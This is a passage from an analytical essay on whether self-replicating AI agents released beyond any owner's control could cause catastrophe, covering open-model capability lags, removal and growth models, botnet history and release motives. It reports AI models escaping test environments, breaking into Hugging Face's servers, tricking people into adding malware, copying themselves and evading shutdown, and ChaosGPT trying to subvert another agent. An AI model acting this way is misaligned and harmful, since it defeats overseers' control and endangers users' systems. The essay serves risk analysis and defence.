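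They expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026, if progress continues at its past rate. Small models can already do some of the steps. One with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. When small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at the setup task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones.

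Saxton tested a very small model, with 1 billion parameters, on the cheap computer that controls the lights in his house. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices it was allowed to control. It followed the rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and does not exist. A model that small fits easily on the hardware, but it is a long way from being able to run a cyberattack.

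### What the owner still has to know

Someone who gets instructions from a language model still has to understand them, notice when they are wrong and carry them out. The novices in the biology trials often failed at one of these steps, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge. An agent carries out the task itself. If a command fails, the computer usually returns an error message within seconds, and the agent can correct the command and try again at almost no cost. A failed laboratory experiment can take days to repeat, and the result may not show what went wrong.

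Removing the novice can even improve the result, as it often did in Zhang and colleagues' computer-based biology trial. In Air and colleagues' chain, the prompt contained no attack code or information about the later targets. The agent worked out what to do on each machine, so in principle the person who typed the prompt did not need to understand the attacks.

But none of these experiments used a novice. Specialists chose the models, built the harnesses and prepared the targets. Guan and colleagues' work suggests that this expertise mattered. Their model kept making errors when it tried to install itself, until they wrote special tools for the routine parts. It then installed itself on 88 per cent of the machines it had broken into. They argue that harness quality limits such agents more than model ability does. Air and colleagues used ordinary harnesses, and their open models did worse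 at the installation stage.

But a good harness is software. It takes skill to write but very little to use, and its author can give it to everyone at once, as happened with Metasploit. Guan and colleagues withheld theirs for this reason and plan to share it only with researchers they have vetted. Withholding it will delay others who want to build one, but probably not for long, because language models are good at writing software.

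Even with a finished harness, the owner needs some skill. Running a large model on a rented server is routine for a programmer but difficult for many other people, although they can ask a chatbot for help. The owner also has to check whether the agent is doing anything useful before abandoning it, and pay for the server without leaving an obvious trail. The most important skill may be choosing a goal that the agent can achieve and that would do great harm. An agent doesn't hurt many people by copying itself to 20 computers, and using those computers to cause a disaster may require knowledge of a particular power grid or hospital that neither the owner nor the model has.

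So the second premise, that a release takes little skill, is close to true for launching an agent and for letting it attack weakly protected machines. It is much less certain for releases that do city-scale damage. An agent also can't do the physical work a plan involves unless it can persuade or pay someone to do it.

### How far open models are behind

Anyone who wants to release an agent beyond any company's control needs an open-weight model, so how soon they can use a new ability depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

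AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag, published in July 2026, combines two comparisons. The first used 70 short tasks, ranging from ones that need only a general technical background to ones that normally take more than ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The second used the longer attacks against simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 did only as well as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it had fewer networks than short tasks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. An earlier AISI report used other organizations' data to estimate a lag of four to eight months for AI in general.

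A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability if the best models have just improved sharply. This happened in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest advances in hacking that AISI had recorded. In July, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack. GLM-5.2 had averaged 11 steps, and the best American models 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven.

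The difference was even larger in a test of turning known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The best closed models managed to run arbitrary code in about half of the 41 cases, while K3 never did. However, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap more to unreliability in long operations than to a lack of basic security knowledge. If that is correct, this unreliability matters more for released agents than for ordinary cybercrime, because a criminal supervising an agent can correct it when it loses track of its task, but a released agent has nobody to do so.

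This advantage of the closed models may already have shrunk. If Nathan Lambert was right that GLM-5.3, released in August, had reached Mythos's level, open models took about four months to catch up with April's advances.

The strongest open models need far more hardware than a TV box or a gaming computer, so publishing one does not immediately let everyone run it. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2 at spreading across unprotected devices about six months after its release. Adding the four-month lag between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 gives about ten months for an ability to pass from a leading closed model to one that runs on cheap hardware. This estimate is rough because it combines a measurement from one set of tasks with a forecast for another. But it suggests that defenders who wait until ordinary people can afford to run a dangerous agent will have had less than a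 year's warning.

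## Whether a release can be undone

A short warning would matter less if people could reverse a release that went wrong. People can stop an agent without getting its published weights back, and even an agent that nobody can stop may not do lasting harm. Many writers nonetheless assume that a release is irreversible, usually because published weights stay public forever.

### Recall, removal and repair

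A release may be impossible to undo in three ways. Nobody can *recall* a model's published weights, because anyone may have kept a copy. It may be impossible to *remove* every running copy of an agent, because somebody has to find each computer running one. And it may be impossible to *repair* the damage, even after all the agents are gone.

These problems can occur separately. Nobody can recall Llama 2, but this hardly adds to the danger from released agents, because the model is too weak to keep one going for long. Removing the malware NotPetya was easier than repairing the damage it did. In June 2017 it wiped computers around the world, spreading partly by using the hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency. Most of the damage happened within a day or so, and companies then cleared the malware from their networks, but those without backups lost their data for good. The shipping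 company Maersk recovered, reinstalling about 45,000 computers in ten days.

Arguments about open models often move from the claim that nobcan recall released weights to the claim that nobody can remove the agents or repair the damage. The seven-step argument for an easy-nukes world includes the observation that nobody can recall weights and the forecast that agents will copy themselves faster than people can remove them. People who hear that publication is "irreversible" may take the observation as evidence for the forecast. It supports the forecast only in that somebody can launch the agent again after a successful clean-up, though the second launch would face defenders who had already dealt with the first.

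Experts' definitions of "loss of control" differ on whether control can be regained. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, found that the *International AI Safety Report* and the *Singapore Consensus* both describe a situation with no clear path to regaining control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't necessarily imply that the loss is permanent. Stix and colleagues propose rating an event's severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) separately from its persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They reserve "strict" loss of control for the most severe and permanent outcomes, such as human extinction. An agent population that did great damage and took governments two years to clear up would be a "bounded" loss of control, because people could contain it, though perhaps at great cost.

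Whether people can repair the damage matters most for Bostrom's conclusion. An economic collapse that people can repair in three years is too short to count as devastation in his sense, even if some of the agents are still running afterwards. Mass death cannot be repaired. Agents that only send spam would cause neither economic collapse nor mass death, even if they ran permanently.

### Time to respond, and time to adapt

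A nuclear explosion is over almost at once, but survivors know it has happened and can start rescuing people. Agents that spread over weeks give defenders time to patch the flaws the agents exploit, close their accounts and warn the owners of infected machines. That time helps only if defenders notice the agents, and the agents can also use it to adapt.

An agent can try another method when one fails and leave notes for later copies, as the small models in Zhou and Freeman's tests did. In *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, Mogensen (2026) likewise says that the Toronto worm learns as it spreads.

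Natural selection could also play a part, according to *Personality Self-Replicators*, a LessWrong post from early 2026. The post points out that an agent can change its own instructions by adding a line to a text file. Copies whose changes help them survive will leave more copies, whether or not any of them planned it. Defenders could accidentally speed this up, since they will tend to remove the most conspicuous agents first and leave the less conspicuous ones to multiply.

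Editing a text file doesn't make the underlying model more capable, and the post predicts that the model's abilities will limit what selection can achieve. Copies of one model also probably share its weaknesses. In May 2017 a security researcher noticed that the WannaCry worm checked for an unregistered web address. He registered it, and most of the worm's spread stopped that day because every copy made the same check. An agent is unlikely to have such a switch, but language models sometimes obey instructions hidden in the text they read, so defenders could plant text that makes many copies stop or reveal themselves. It is uncertain how long this would work.

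### METR's rogue replication model

METR examined the problem of removal in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024). According to Air and colleagues, METR treated autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. In its scenario, agents obtain a model's weights, earn money (through online fraud, for example), and buy more processors to run more copies. METR looked for a step at which this process would be certain to fail and found none.

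Its main reason why shutdown would be hard was that the agents could spread themselves across many small, hidden groups of processors. The police can raid one large data centre, but they would have much more trouble finding hundreds of small sites that the agents have rented or bought under false names in several countries. This part of the model doesn't require hacking, because an agent can run on computers it pays for. But "no decisive barrier" is a modest finding, because each step could still fail most of the time, and a population of agents that fails often enough will die out.

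Experiments since then have shown that agents can do much of the copying. In the chain that Air and colleagues built, each copy had its own weights and software, so it no longer depended on anything outside its machine. In a few trials, the agent chose unprompted to download the weights from Hugging Face instead. Hugging Face could block those downloads by removing the model, but this would not affect copies that carry their own weights.

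Defenders have to detect a self-replicating agent before they can remove it, and such agents do leave traces. Air and colleagues list very large file transfers, unusual processor activity, new programs that run models, and network scans. They also give reasons why defenders might miss these signs. Their agents moved the weights in several different ways and set up each copy differently, so there was no fixed pattern to search for. Companies that work with AI also routinely move large models. And a copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the security company Mandiant reported in 2024 that organizations typically took 10 days to detect an intrusion.

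Leading developers have made replication a lower priority in their safety policies. Anthropic at first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, downgraded it in 2024 to a checkpoint that did not require them, and dropped it from that set of thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up releases. These decisions are not evidence that removing the agents would be easy, and nobody has properly tested whether it would be. Neither Air and colleagues nor the Toronto researchers had a team of defenders trying to remove them.

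### Old worms and botnets

The best evidence about removal comes from botnets, networks of hijacked computers that take orders from an operator. The worm Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected several million Windows computers within months, although Microsoft had already published a patch. Infected machines checked a list of web addresses for orders, and the list changed daily. Security companies and internet authorities worked out the list in advance and registered or blocked the addresses, which largely kept the operators from using their botnet.

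That did not remove the worm from the machines. Six years later, researchers at Delft University of Technology still found about a million infected computers. If the peak was around five million, the number halved only about every two and a half years. Many owners presumably didn't know or didn't care, since the worm was doing them little harm by then.

Mirai was far easier to remove from a single device. It existed only in the device's working memory, so restarting the device deleted it. But Mirai got in through unchanged factory passwords, and unless the owner also changed the password, another infected device would usually reinfect it within minutes. Mirai infected about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours in August 2016 and about 600,000 at its peak. That September, one of its creators published the source code. Three men pleaded guilty in 2017, but other people had already made their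 own versions, and new ones have kept appearing. Arresting the men could not take back the code, much as arresting somebody who had released an agent would not take back its weights.

Even a large police operation may stop malware only temporarily. *Personality Self-Replicators* gives the example of Emotet, which criminals used to break into computers and install other malicious software. In 2021, police from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests, but it was spreading again within a year.

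Emotet came back because people rebuilt it. If an agent's owner has abandoned it, there may be nobody to rebuild it, so removal should be more lasting. But defenders also lose their best method, which is to cut infected machines off from their operator. Security companies defeated Conficker this way without cleaning most of the machines, because an infected computer that gets no orders is fairly harmless. A released agent makes its own decisions, so cutting it off from its owner would not stop it. Defenders would have to clean the machines themselves or cut off something else that the agent needs.

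Some agents have such a weak point. Most copies of the Toronto worm, for example, depended on the few machines that could run the model. Removing one of those machines would disable many copies at once, unless they could find another model to use.

### A growth example

Removal doesn't have to be perfect to work, but it does have to be fast enough. Suppose that a population of agents would double every 5 days if nobody interfered, and that defenders remove half of any group of copies within 10 days, then half of the remainder in the next 10 days, and so on. Over 10 days, copying multiplies the population by four and removal halves it, so it doubles. In general, if *D* is the doubling time without removal and *H* is the time it takes to remove half of any group, the actual doubling time *T* is given by

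1/*T* = 1/*D* − 1/*H*.

When *H* is smaller than *D*, *T* is negative and the population shrinks. If the doubling time is 5 days, defenders therefore have to remove half of any group of copies in less than 5 days. The table starts with 1,000 copies.

| Time to remove half of any group | What the population does | Copies after 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | Doubles every 5 days | About 1 billion |
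| 10 days | Doubles every 10 days | About 1 million |
| 5 days | Stays the same | 1,000 |
| 4 days | Halves every 20 days | About 30 |
| 2.5 days | Halves every 5 days | Probably none |

A small change in the defenders' speed makes a large difference near the threshold. Defenders who need 10 days face a million copies after 100 days, while those who need 4 days face about 30. Better detection could therefore make an apparently hopeless outbreak manageable, and an agent that became slightly better at hiding could have the opposite effect.

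The 5-day figure is an assumption, though it is close to Zhou and Freeman's estimate that a worm on TV boxes would double every few days. The 10-day figure matches Mandiant's, but the comparison favors defenders because Mandiant measured how long organizations took to detect an intrusion, not to remove it, and left out intrusions that nobody found. The owner of a TV box may never check for one. If people removed agents from such devices as slowly as they removed Conficker, removal would barely slow growth.

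Copying could also be faster. If a population doubled every hour, one copy would become nearly 17 million in a day, and removal would make no difference after a 10-day delay in detection. Nothing suggests that this growth rate is realistic. In Air and colleagues' experiment, making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes once the agent had a target, but finding suitable targets would probably take much longer.

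The example also assumes that every copy is equally good at spreading, that old copies are no harder to find than new ones, and that neither side improves. It leaves out actions that remove many copies at once. Its least realistic assumption is an unlimited supply of vulnerable machines. Real growth slows as agents run out of new targets, so the billion copies in the first row are not a forecast.

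The outcome then depends on whether owners fix the flaw when they remove the agent. With the 5-day and 10-day figures, each copy makes two others on average before somebody removes it. If cleaned machines stay vulnerable, as Mirai's victims often did, a simple epidemic model predicts that the infection settles at about half of the vulnerable machines and stays there. If owners do fix the flaw, the outbreak infects about 80 per cent of the vulnerable machines over its course and then dies out.

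The number of machines that agents could hijack depends on how much computing power their model needs. Agents that need a data-centre processor would run out of targets early, while worms built on small models might use household devices, which are far more numerous. Agents that rent machines instead of hijacking them avoid this limit, but they have to earn the money to pay.

### Agents that rent a company's model

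An agent can also copy itself without copying a model. *Personality Self-Replicators* is about agents like those made with OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents, which became very popular in early 2026. Each OpenClaw agent is distinguished from others by a few text files that contain its character, instructions and memories. The agent thinks by sending requests to a model that a company hosts. To reproduce, it only has to copy its files to another computer, then install and start OpenClaw there.

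In the post's example, Alice tells her agent to copy itself to a cloud server. While she sleeps, the agent uses her login to create the server, copies its files over and starts a second agent with the same personality. This is harmless as long as Alice is paying attention, but it becomes a problem when nobody is in charge of the copies or when they start running scams to pay their bills.

The text files take up about 50 kilobytes, whereas the weights in Air and colleagues' experiment took up about 119 gigabytes, over two million times as much. At 10 megabits a second, a slow home connection would take more than a day to upload the weights and a fraction of a second to upload the text files. So an agent that copies only its files avoids the large transfers that might expose it. It also doesn't need an expensive processor, and the author mentions that some companies host small programs for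 free.

This convenience makes the agent depend on others, so it is easier to remove. Whoever hosts the server can turn it off. The company that provides the model can refuse the agent's requests, which would stop every copy that uses the model, wherever the copy is running. Banks and card companies can block the agent's payments. Defenders can also look for security flaws in OpenClaw, which has had many, although its developers fix them quickly.

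According to the post, refusal by the model's provider would only partly work, because an agent can switch to another company's model or split a suspicious task into pieces that look innocent. Early in 2026, only the most sophisticated models could keep an agent going for long, which gave a few companies a lot of power over such agents. That power is shrinking as open-weight models improve. Several companies may sell access to the same open model, and all of them would have to refuse. If the agent rents a processor and runs the model itself, no provider can refuse it, and its copies are as hard to stop as any other agent's.

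Cutting off the money has similar limits. The author expects many agents to use cryptocurrency, and suspects that they could move to new tokens faster than anyone could shut down the old ones. But an agent still has to find someone who will sell it computing power for its tokens. Overall, the author thinks that shutdown could be anything from simple to very difficult, and that the likely harm resembles that of computer viruses: scams, spam and wasted computing power. The author recommends that hosting companies, model providers and financial firms plan their responses now, since a small population is easier to eliminate than one that has been through many rounds of selection.

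### What had happened by late 2026

By October 2026, "rogue AI" was often in the news, and *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) divided such activity into types. *Breaking in* means entering someone else's computer system without permission. *Breaking out* means leaving the environment in which developers had confined the AI. Both had happened. *Full escape*, in which an AI gets beyond its developer's control, and *insider infiltration*, in which it subverts an organization from within, were still hypothetical, though Sourbut thought they might be close.

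Sourbut's main example is a security test at OpenAI, described in *AI models broke out of a testing environment* (Bloch, 2026). Two models broke out of their test environment through a previously unknown flaw, then broke into Hugging Face's servers for information that would help them pass the test. Hugging Face's security team eventually noticed the intrusion and stopped it.

*AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described this and similar incidents at Anthropic under a headline about models that "escape". In Sourbut's terms, the models had not fully escaped. This matters for removal because a developer can switch off a model that is still running on its own computers. The victim detected the attack, which is encouraging, but the delay in learning who was responsible is less so. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed days later that its models had carried it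 out. That disclosure would have been impossible if nobody had been responsible for the agents.

AI agents may try to break into systems by deceiving people instead of exploiting a technical flaw. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that, during tests by AISI, models from Anthropic and OpenAI tried to trick real people into adding malware to an open-source project. If they had succeeded, the malware could have reached everyone who installed the software. Removing it would have meant tracing all those installations, even after the models were switched off.

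A later case looks more like a released agent. On 26 October, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* that a malicious agent was searching for language models that their owners had left exposed online. It hijacked them and recruited other agents into an operation to mine cryptocurrency. Somebody presumably collects the cryptocurrency, so this seems closer to ordinary crime than to an abandoned agent. It also isn't a full escape in Sourbut's sense if criminals launched the agent on purpose. But hijacked models could make personality self-replicators harder to stop, because an agent that runs on a stranger's model has no account for a company to close.

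A full escape might not be obvious when it happened. A quiet agent that pays its bills would look to a hosting company much like any other program that sends requests to a language model. Verma argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (December 2026) that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. The lack of a known case is therefore better evidence that no escaped agent population has yet done great damage than that no such population exists.

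## How many people would release agents, and how much harm each release could do

A released agent that nobody notices may also be doing little harm. Whether such agents could devastate civilization depends on how many people would release them and how much damage each release would do. Bostrom has a fairly good argument that at least a few people would release them. The evidence about damage is weaker, and nearly all of it comes from attacks that people directed themselves.

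### One person in a million

Bostrom assumes only that a randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to destroy a city. By the law of large numbers, the share of a very large population that wants to will be close to that chance. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is undeterrable. If each person has a one-in-a-million chance of being undeterrable, a world of 8 billion people almost certainly contains between 7,800 and 8,200 such people.

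The number of such people is harder to predict in small groups. At a rate of one in a million, a group of 10 million would contain ten on average, but anything from four to seventeen would be unsurprising, and a group of one million would have a 37 per cent chance of containing none. Even for a large group, the estimate is only as accurate as the rate, and Bostrom offers one in a million as a plausible figure, not a measurement.

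Airline pilots and most American adults already have the means to kill many strangers, so how often they do it provides a rough check. A pilot can kill everyone on board by crashing the plane. Investigators have concluded that pilots deliberately crashed passenger airliners at least three times since 1994, and they suspect it in several other cases. If the world had about 200,000 airline pilots on average over that period, about one pilot in every one to two million did this each year. In the United States, where most adults can buy a gun, about half a dozen public shootings a year kill four or more people, or roughly one shooting for every 40 million adults.

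These are annual rates, while Bostrom's figure of one in a million is a share of the population. Over 20 years they add up to between one person in 50,000 and one in 2 million, so his figure falls within the range. But presumably few of these killers wanted to end civilization, and nobody knows how many would have destroyed a city if that had been just as easy. His figure is a reasonable guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

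### The expected-harm calculation

For agent releases, the four factors behind the easy-nukes argument give an expected harm of

capable people × willing share × success rate × harm per successful release.

If all 8 billion people could release a dangerous agent and one in a million did, there would be 8,000 releases. Assuming every release succeeded, each would have to kill about 150,000 people for 15 per cent of humanity to die, which is close to the usual upper estimate of deaths at Hiroshima. If only 10 million people could release one, fewer than the number of professional programmers in the world, the same rate would produce ten releases. Each would then have to kill about 120 million people, more than died in the Second World War.

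| Capable people | Releasers, at one in a million | Deaths needed per release if all succeed | Deaths needed per success if one in ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 8,000 | 150,000 | 1.5 million |
| 100 million | 100 | 12 million | 120 million |
| 10 million | 10 | 120 million | 1.2 billion |

Bostrom's economic threshold requires a loss of more than $50 trillion a year for over a decade. With 8,000 releasers, each would have to do more than $6 billion of damage every year. The NotPetya cyberattack did about $10 billion of damage, according to a White House estimate, so 8,000 attacks of that size a year would in theory be more than enough. With ten releasers, each would have to do as much damage as 500 NotPetya attacks every year.

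The first row of the table is an extreme case, since it counts infants and people who have never used a computer. Many millions of people can already launch an agent, but the calculation depends on how many could launch one that kills on this scale. As far as anyone knows, that number is zero. It could rise quickly if somebody published a model and a harness that together made such an attack routine.

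People who gain the ability to cause harm through AI agents may also be more willing to use it than today's experts. Someone who has spent years learning a difficult skill has usually held a job and worked with colleagues, who might notice signs of trouble. If agents make the skill unnecessary, people who would have been excluded during those years of training and work could cause harm too.

Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to cause mass destruction, would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that nobody knows how destructive a new technology will be, so the number of attackers needed for a disaster could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Halving the residual prevents disaster only when that number lies between the residual's old size and its new one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an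 order of magnitude, so halving changes the outcome in about 10 per cent of cases if the uncertainty covers three orders of magnitude, and in about 5 per cent if it covers six.

For AI agents, harm per release is the most important number to estimate because it is so uncertain. It could range from a few dollars in damage to millions of deaths, while estimates of the share of people willing to release agents might be wrong by a factor of ten.

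### Where the multiplication goes wrong

The calculation treats releases as separate events with a typical size. This works reasonably well for bombs, because each one destroys one place and leaves the next as vulnerable as before, but it works badly for agents that spread themselves.

One release of a self-spreading agent may do more damage than all the others combined. Suppose that one release in 1,000 kills 1.2 billion people and the rest do no harm. The average is 1.2 million deaths per release, but there is about a 90 per cent chance that the first 100 releases would all be harmless. A long run of harmless releases would then be weak evidence that the average is low. It would be stronger evidence if people could see why the agents failed, such as being unable to earn money or being removed by defenders within hours.

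Multiplying the number of releases by the harm from one can also overstate the total. If ten people release agents that exploit the same flaw in the same 10 million computers, the agents compete for those computers, and ten releases may do little more damage than one. The first outbreak also alerts the software's maker, who can publish a patch that protects everyone who installs it. After a nuclear explosion, there is no similar fix to protect other cities.

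Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) that AI was helping people find and repair software flaws faster than ever. He said major companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

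But a patch protects only those who install it. Before either attack, Microsoft had patched the flaw that WannaCry and NotPetya exploited, and WannaCry gave companies worldwide a reason to install the patch. NotPetya still caused enormous damage six weeks later, partly because it could also steal login details from an infected machine and use them to enter patched ones.

Many weaknesses are specific to one organization, such as a password an employee left in a public file or a database left unprotected, so no software company can fix them for everyone. Agents can look for such mistakes one by one, which older worms could not do. When agents exploit these weaknesses, separate releases are more like separate bombs, because fixing one organization's mistake does not protect the next.

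Simultaneous attacks can also make one another worse. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*, reports that some security firms no longer have the capacity to help everyone who asks. They blame AI for the rise in attacks, though not all firms agree. A tenth outbreak could do more damage than it would have alone if the experts who would contain it are still working on the first nine.

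### Destruction, curiosity and belief in AI autonomy

ChaosGPT is the best-known attempt to use an AI agent to harm humanity. Somebody launched it in April 2023 with Auto-GPT, a free program that lets a language model work towards a goal in a loop and that had appeared about a week earlier. Its instructions were to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023), the agent searched the web for the most destructive weapons and found an article about the Soviet Union's Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear device ever tested. It decided to tweet about the bomb to attract followers with similar interests. Its account had 19 followers, and it had posted two tweets. It also started a second agent to research weapons, but that agent said it was concerned only with peace. ChaosGPT tried to trick it into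 ignoring its instructions, failed, and went back to searching.

ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, and could do little except search and tweet. It was never really abandoned, because its owner was making videos of it. The episode supports Bostrom in one respect, since it took only about a week for somebody to tell a new kind of agent to destroy humanity. But a person who does this for an audience, with such a weak agent, may be joking, and nobody can tell whether the same person would launch one that could succeed.

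Curiosity has caused damage before. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the early internet, though he said he had not meant to harm anything. The worm checked whether a computer was already infected before copying itself. Morris worried that administrators would block it by making their computers falsely report an infection, so he programmed it to copy itself anyway in one case out of seven. That was far too often, and thousands of computers slowed down or stopped as copies piled up. A common estimate is that the worm reached about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time. Morris was not part of the apocalyptic residual, and he would probably have noticed the mistake with more careful testing.

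Other people might release an agent because they think it should be free. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, expect some developers to launch agents with their own money and minimal outside control as open-ended experiments. They compare this to the early days of Bitcoin and the World Wide Web, and also list ideology as a motive. Some respected researchers believe that AI will and should take over from humanity. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should embrace this succession. He did not call for anyone to release agents, but someone who shares his view and is less patient might release one.

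Nobody has reliable figures for how many people hold such views strongly enough to act on them, but they could easily outnumber people who want mass destruction. Their agents would probably have harmless goals, which limits the expected damage. However, somebody who believes that an agent has a right to exist will try to make it hard to shut down, and others may then protect it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a piece of speculative design, depicts people defending ownerless agents as "digital wildlife", much as Americans protect wild mustangs.

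### Profit, and losing an owner by accident

Money is a more common motive. Qu and colleagues describe several partly independent agents, including Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social-media account and cryptocurrency wallet. Hu and Fangting report that agents in Spore.fun, a project that began in 2024, hold their own wallets, create digital tokens to pay their running costs, and produce successor agents. Some lines have survived and others have died out under market pressure, and the descendants' behaviour has diverged.

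The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that an agent with a wallet still depends on the people who run its model or servers. Qu and colleagues add that most such agents have a single source of income, usually issuing joke cryptocurrencies, so one change in a platform's rules could ruin them. They conclude that no fully self-sustaining agent exists yet.

The margin between an agent's income and its running costs may be small. Qu and colleagues cite one person's account of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or $1.20 an hour if it ran all the time. They also cite a developer's claim that its model can run for about a dollar an hour. The two figures come from different systems, and automated blogging on that scale is unlikely to stay profitable for long. In a late 2025 test on realistic freelance projects, a leading agent completed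 only 2.5 per cent of them. Models have improved a lot since then, so earning money may already be easier for agents.

A profitable agent can also lose its owner without anybody deciding to release it. The owner may die, lose the password to the wallet, or belong to an online organization that dissolves. Hu and Fangting compare the resulting agents to feral animals, which keep the abilities people bred into them but no longer have anyone responsible for them. An agent that runs out of money stops, but on some blockchain-based systems anyone can revive it years later by sending it funds.

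Owners' deaths could produce far more ownerless agents than malice. Suppose that 10 million people own self-funding agents and that one owner in 500 dies each year. About 20,000 agents would lose their owners annually, while Bostrom's rate would put ten people in the residual. Heirs would shut down many of the agents, and others would stop when a payment failed. Those still running would mostly be trading or writing advertisements. But Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to maximize income may discover that fraud pays better than honest work, and an absent owner can't correct it.

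### Why most criminals would want to keep control

An agent that nobody controls is risky for a criminal because it may keep the money, attack a victim the criminal would rather avoid, or attract the police. In May 2021 the DarkSide ransomware group attacked Colonial Pipeline, which then shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States for several days. DarkSide said it wanted to make money, not cause problems for society, and promised to check its partners' targets in future. It disbanded within days, and American investigators recovered much of the ransom. An agent that shut down fuel supplies on its own initiative would be a liability for such a group.

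Qu and colleagues describe ways of dividing an agent's earnings that show the same conflict. If the copies share one wallet with their developer, the developer receives the income and can stop the copies by withdrawing the money. If each copy has a separate wallet, the developer loses both income and control. Qu and colleagues therefore expect the first arrangements to be ones that pay the developer.

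However, one of these arrangements gives the developer income without much control. Each copy keeps a private wallet for its expenses and sends part of any surplus to the developer. A criminal could collect these payments while the agent ran itself, and the agent would be harder for a company to disable because it would not depend on the criminal's accounts. Investigators could still try to trace the payments, but that may not worry a criminal in a country that refuses to extradite.

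Most criminals prefer to keep control of their agents, which reduces the number of abandoned agents but does not eliminate them. This preference matters less in the short run, because a directed attack can do just as much damage as an abandoned agent.

### Whether motive is now the main limit

When an act is cheap and easy enough, nearly everyone who wants to do it can, so the number of attempts depends mainly on how many people want to. This is probably already true of launching a badly behaved agent, but ability still limits who can launch one that could destroy a city. The absence of a catastrophe so far is therefore almost no evidence of how many people would cause one if they could.

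In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work. If that is right, cheaper agents will mostly lead to more attacks of familiar kinds by people who were already hostile.

But making release cheap and quick can also increase the number of willing people, because a weak motive is then enough. Somebody mildly curious about what an unsupervised agent would do won't spend $10,000 and three months finding out, but might spend $5 and an evening. Most people with such a weak motive would also be easy to discourage, perhaps with a realistic threat of prosecution or a warning on the download page. Neither would stop the apocalyptic residual. Qu and colleagues doubt that legal risk will deter people who act from ideology, malice or a love of experiment when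 launching an agent costs so little. They are probably right about malice, but the effect on experimenters depends more on whether the law treats releasing an unsupervised agent as a prank or as a serious crime.

### The unilateralist's curse

People who want to help could also release a dangerous agent. Suppose any one of several people could release an agent that would repair insecure computers but do more harm than good overall. Each person independently estimates the benefits and harms, and releases the agent only if the benefits look larger. Most will correctly decide against it, but the release happens if even one of them is too optimistic.

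The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that people's errors in estimating the value of a release are independent and normally distributed, and that its true value is two standard deviations below zero. Each person then has about a 2.3 per cent chance of mistakenly thinking the release beneficial. The chance of a release is 21 per cent with ten people and 90 per cent with 100. The risk rises even if nobody is more reckless or less intelligent, because whether the release happens depends on the person who most overestimates its value.

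The example assumes that people err independently. In practice, people read the same articles and copy one another's opinions, so they tend to make the same mistakes. This lowers the chance that at least one person errs but raises the chance that many err together.

In Bostrom's Szilard story, the opponent of the ban who publishes the secret may be such a person. The same problem affects the publication of model weights, where one company's misjudgement is enough for them to be released.

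Well-meaning people can correct for the unilateralist's curse, unlike people who want destruction. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that someone considering acting alone give weight to the judgement of others who could have acted and did not. A hobbyist who notices that no security company has released a self-spreading repair agent should ask whether companies considered it and decided against it. But this advice works only if the hobbyist hears it, and the people most confident in their own judgement may be the least likely to follow it.

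Because of the unilateralist's curse, the size of the apocalyptic residual is also a poor estimate of the number of releases. If enough people can release agents, well-meaning releases could be much more frequent than hostile ones. They should also do less harm on average, because the people behind them would give the agents safer goals and help clean up afterwards.

### How much damage attacks have done

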